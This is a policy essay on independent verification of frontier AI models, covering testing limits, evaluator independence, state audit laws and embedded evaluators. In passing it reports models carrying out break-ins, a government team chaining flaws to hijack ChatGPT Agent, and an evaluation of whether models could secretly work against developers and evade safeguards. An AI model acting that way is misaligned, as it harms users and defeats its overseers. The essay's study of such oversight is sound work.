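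Tests can also track broad trends. In February, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks. Each estimate depends on a limited set of tasks, and AISI's set has only six that take a person eight hours or more. But similar estimates from two different sets are better evidence of rapid progress than either estimate alone.

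Testers can sometimes show that a model is unable to do something if its performance falls far enough short of what the task requires. In early 2024, according to AISI, the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks. That was enough to conclude, without a precise estimate, that they couldn't take over a corporate network by themselves. This argument weakens as models improve. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, even with the small allowance of 2.5 million tokens, so its performance in those tests is no longer comfortably below an alarming level.

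No test can show that a highly capable model is incapable of a dangerous task whatever the prompt, tools or budget, or that it will behave after release as it did when evaluators were watching. A tester can report only that a team with a certain level of skill and funding tried to make the model do the task and failed. That result is still useful if the team was at least as capable as the likely attackers and had access to the same tools.

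A demonstrated attack is enough to justify warning hospitals or blocking a model. Approving a model relies on testers having found nothing, so a binding test gives stronger grounds for blocking a model than for approving one.

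## Who could do the verifying

The value of a report that testers found nothing dangerous depends on who did the testing. Testers need the skill to draw out a model's worst behaviour, enough access and time to try, and enough independence to publish a result the company dislikes. Five kinds of tester might do the work, but none has all three.

| Candidate | Skill | Access | Independence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
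| Companies' own staff | Highest | Full | Weak, since the company employs them |
| Contracted evaluators, such as METR | High, but in small organisations | Whatever the company grants, often for days | Partial, since they need the company's cooperation |
| Government institutes, such as the UK's AISI | High in hacking and weapons | By agreement with the company | Good towards companies, weaker towards politicians |
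| University scientists | Broad, with less experience inside AI companies | Mostly released models | Good, though a company can close their accounts |
| Accounting and certification firms | High in checking procedures, lower in testing models | Records and staff, under contract | Partial, since the client pays |

Companies' own staff know the most about their models but can still miss serious failures. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, point out that Anthropic discovered three break-ins by its models only months later, when OpenAI's announcement prompted it to review its records. They contrast AI with aviation, where Boeing doesn't decide alone whether an aircraft may fly. However, the American regulator let Boeing employees approve much of the 737 MAX on its behalf, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

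Employees who talk to outsiders may also risk their jobs. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three people in the autumn. Two of them believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said all three had broken its rules on sensitive information.

Contracted evaluators are often short of time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release but got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Evaluators are also short of staff. METR secured about $71 million in commitments in six months of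 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, but it has fewer than 50 full-time employees. The field consists of a few dozen organisations.

Government institutes can attract very good people. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI's team found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent. The testers first thought an attacker couldn't exploit them. They then combined the flaws with a way to hijack the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the agent's user on other websites. CAISI had early access to the product, but it attacked the released version.

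Universities have far more scientists than the evaluators do, but those scientists have less protection. A researcher who tries to make a chatbot give dangerous advice may be breaking its terms of use. A June 2025 expert report for California's governor found that companies discourage such work "by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers", according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*.

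Accountants see an opportunity in verification. In EY's *AI assessments* (2025), the head of an international accountants' association calls delivering trust the foundation of her profession. Accountants know how to check whether a company followed its own procedures, but a firm that can confirm a company tested its model's biology capabilities may not be able to judge whether the test was any good.

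### What three states have set up

Illinois will be the first American state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law in July 2026, and the annual audits begin in 2028. According to a commentary in The Korea Times by James and Chase Malackowski, who founded an AI assurance company, auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and show competence, including experience with experts in frontier model safety. They may not share a financial interest with the developer. The law doesn't require auditors to be licensed or create a board to discipline them.

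The Malackowskis think many specialist evaluators would fail the independence rule because they have research relationships with the companies. But they describe the law as forbidding a shared financial interest, and a research partnership may not involve one. METR is a borderline case because it takes no payment from AI companies but uses their products without paying for all the computing power.

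The Illinois audit also covers only part of what people want to know. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from an American advocacy group, distinguishes checking whether a developer follows its safety framework from checking whether the framework is adequate. Suppose a company promises to ask each new model 20 biology questions and does so. An auditor could truthfully report that the company kept its promise, even though 20 questions would reveal very little.

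An early version of California's 2025 law on frontier AI would have required annual audits from 2030, to give an auditing industry time to grow, according to the California State Assembly (2025). The final law dropped this requirement. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on who may do such work, summarised in Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

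From January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law to register. Auditors must keep their reports for ten years. They may not review their own earlier work or have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They may not assign anyone to an audit who had material responsibility for its subject at the company during the previous 12 months. An engineer who ran a developer's safety tests could therefore audit them 13 months after leaving, if she had no other conflict.

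SB 813 adds a voluntary credential for *independent verification organisations*, which assess AI systems for safety and risk. Newsom has ordered the state to publish the criteria by May 2027. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, but one lets an audit reduce a company's legal liability. This gives companies a reason to buy audits and, unless the state supervises auditors closely, to prefer lenient auditors.

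New York State is funding its own tests of advanced AI systems. In November 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul launched a programme at Binghamton University in which more than 80 scientists will do the testing, using computers from the state's $500 million Empire AI partnership. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the scientists can study only what companies disclose publicly. They might well find that a released model is better at hacking than its developer claimed, but they can't examine a model in internal use or check what happened during training. From January 2027 a state law will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, which will give the scientists more information but no access to unreleased models.

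### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Dario Amodei pledged to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic, which addresses the problem of access. Embedded evaluators work inside the company and can watch a model during training, talk to employees and follow release decisions. Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI.

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture for embedded evaluation. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's and that each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. It also says there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

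On the day of that announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what makes an evaluator independent. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists the letter's minimum conditions: no frontier AI company should own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant business with such companies, and its payment should not depend on its findings. Jefferson Public Radio, apparently describing the same letter after it had passed 200 signatures, adds that evaluators should have full editorial control and the same access as the company's safety staff. The signatories also want each company to admit several evaluators.

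The Accenture arrangement appears to meet some of these conditions. Anthropic doesn't own Accenture, nobody has reported a payment that depends on results, and the promised access seems good enough. But it appears to fail the condition about other business, because Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of its AI tools, according to NPR. Editorial control is unsettled, because Anthropic hasn't said what Accenture may publish without its agreement. Anthropic is also talking to METR about joining, with METR using its own funds, which would help with the last condition.

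OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes many of the terms.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR proposed; a second assessment is under discussion |
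| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |

These are serious evaluations by capable people, and no law required OpenAI to allow them, but the assessors have much less access than employees do. They can't read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which employees they may talk to. None of the four will audit whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The three dismissed employees called the agreements a retreat from Altman's pledge.

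Apollo's terms for publication are better than they first appear. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers would at least know that something was missing, provided employees had felt free to mention it to Apollo.

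### When the client can drop the evaluator

Suppose an evaluator has five clients, all frontier developers paying the same fee. If a harsh report drives one away, the evaluator loses a fifth of its income. An accounting firm with 500 clients paying equal fees would lose 0.2%. The evaluator can keep a client without lying, by describing a worrying result as inconclusive or leaving a difficult question for next time.

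Refusing the companies' money reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it. METR's staff still need permission to see unreleased models, and one of them, Rif Saurous, told California senators that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. METR has also disclosed that some people who worked on one of its evaluations have close personal relationships with AI company staff. An evaluator that works mostly without the companies' help faces less of this pressure. In *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research, which studies the risk of losing control of AI, says that losing official relationships with developers would be unwelcome but wouldn't threaten Redwood's existence.

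Credit ratings show how badly this arrangement can fail. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that created mortgage securities paid agencies to rate them and could switch agencies if they expected a poor rating. According to the official American inquiry into the crisis, 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were eventually downgraded. The agencies had skilled analysts and plenty of data, so immature methods can't explain the failure.

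### How other professions learned to check

An insurance investigator founded Underwriters Laboratories, the best-known American product tester, in Chicago in 1894, when faulty electrical equipment was setting buildings on fire. Insurers paid for the early work, and they lost money whenever a tester passed something dangerous. Manufacturers later paid for the tests, but insurers and building inspectors still relied on the laboratory's mark, so a mark that was too easy to get would have lost its value.

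Freedman and Hadfield hope that independent verification will create an insurance market for AI. Such a market could work for ordinary hacking, where insurers can estimate their losses, but it may work less well for an engineered pandemic, which could bankrupt any insurer.

Financial auditing took longer to fix. After the crash of 1929, Congress required public companies to publish accounts checked by independent accountants, but the companies still chose and paid those accountants. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year, after Andersen had approved its misleading accounts for years. Accenture, which was Andersen's consulting arm until they separated in 2000, had no part in Enron's audit, but the case is the obvious warning about an evaluator that does other business with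 its client.

In 2002 Congress banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, made lead partners rotate every five years, and created a board to inspect auditors' work. Companies still pay their own auditors, so regulators supervise the conflict of interest rather than remove it.

An independent auditor can also check the wrong thing. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone, and hundreds of thousands of women received its implants before French regulators stopped the sales in 2010. The German certification firm TÜV Rheinland had visited PIP eight times in about ten years, always with notice. The firm assessed PIP's quality system but never examined the implants. An Illinois audit that checks only a developer's paperwork could fail in the same way.

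The best evidence on how to reduce the conflict comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire their own pollution auditors. In 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues published an experiment covering 473 of these plants. Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, when 59% actually did. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants they audited polluted less.

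The experiment made all these changes at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Repeating a measurement at a chimney is also much easier than repeating a test for loss of control, which researchers have no agreed way to measure. But the Gujarat auditors reported far more honestly even though their skills hadn't changed, which suggests that the same AI evaluators might report differently under different rules.

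### Removing the company's hold

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool, and Anthropic has endorsed pooled or government funding in the long term. A pool alone wouldn't stop a company from choosing the most agreeable evaluator. Having a regulator assign the evaluator would, but the company could still limit the evaluator to, for example, four days and a slow connection. Evaluators therefore also need a legal right to enough time and access.

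ARI's plan combines several of these protections. Developers would pay evaluators through a fund run by a regulator, evaluators would rotate, and no evaluator could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. That cap is hard to set in such a small market. An evaluator with five equal clients gets 20% of its revenue from each, so it would break any lower cap unless it had other income. A huge consultancy would easily stay under the cap, even if it also sold the developer's products. The cap could favour firms like Accenture over specialists like Apollo unless the regulator also bans evaluators from doing other business with the developers they evaluate.

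ARI doubts that a healthy market in private verifiers exists yet, so government examiners would do all the work at first. Later, each developer would choose one accredited verifier for each kind of risk, and the government would either examine the same risk itself or assign a second verifier. If one found the model safe and the other found a serious danger, the regulator would investigate the difference. However, the examiners would have to come from the same small pool of experts, and a politician could pressure them, as critics fear has happened at CAISI.

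A law could give evaluators the right to publish their conclusions without the company's consent, withholding only details that would help an attacker or expose real trade secrets. This would help with the problem that Apollo's contract only partly solves. For outside researchers, the experts who advised California in 2025 wanted a *safe harbour*, a rule that stops a system's maker from punishing people who test it in good faith. New York's 80 scientists could then attack a public chatbot without worrying that the company would close their accounts.

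Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law. In its guidelines, the group asks for expertise ranging from mental health to cybersecurity, and for assessors to examine the incentives inside a company. A small evaluator would struggle to do all that, and a large accounting firm might treat it as a checklist.

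### Proposals for licensed verifiers

Besides its emergency powers, the FRONTIER Act would create licensed verification organisations nationwide. The House bill, from Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, would have them judge whether a developer's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds, which would go further than an Illinois audit. CNBC reports that Fathom, the policy group Freedman runs, helped draft the language. Freedman argues that without government oversight, verifiers that depend on AI companies for revenue could start "rubber-stamping stuff". OpenAI's support for this part of the bill may ease its passage, but it is also a reason to read the rules on independence carefully.

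California's expert group reached similar conclusions on 18 November. Its four members were Hadfield, the former White House officials Alondra Nelson and Jason Goldman, and the Stanford professor Rob Reich. They recommended that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would license auditors and could revoke a licence if an auditor lacked independence or skill. The state would also consider assigning auditors to companies. Companies would have 48 hours to report a critical incident, instead of the current 15 days, and contractors and former employees would get whistleblower protection.

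The legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, promised quick action on incident reports and the power to shut models down, but he doesn't mention licensing or assigning auditors in the statement CalMatters quotes. Those two measures would do more for independence than anything California has enacted.

Other countries have endorsed the general idea. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists the leaders of Finland, Norway, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia and the Netherlands among the first backers of the September call for independent evaluation. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, wants a body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (enikos.gr, *AI*). Member governments fund that agency, so its inspectors don't depend on fees from the nuclear plants they visit. But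 they need the consent of the country they inspect, and an AI agency would have the same difficulty with the United States and China.
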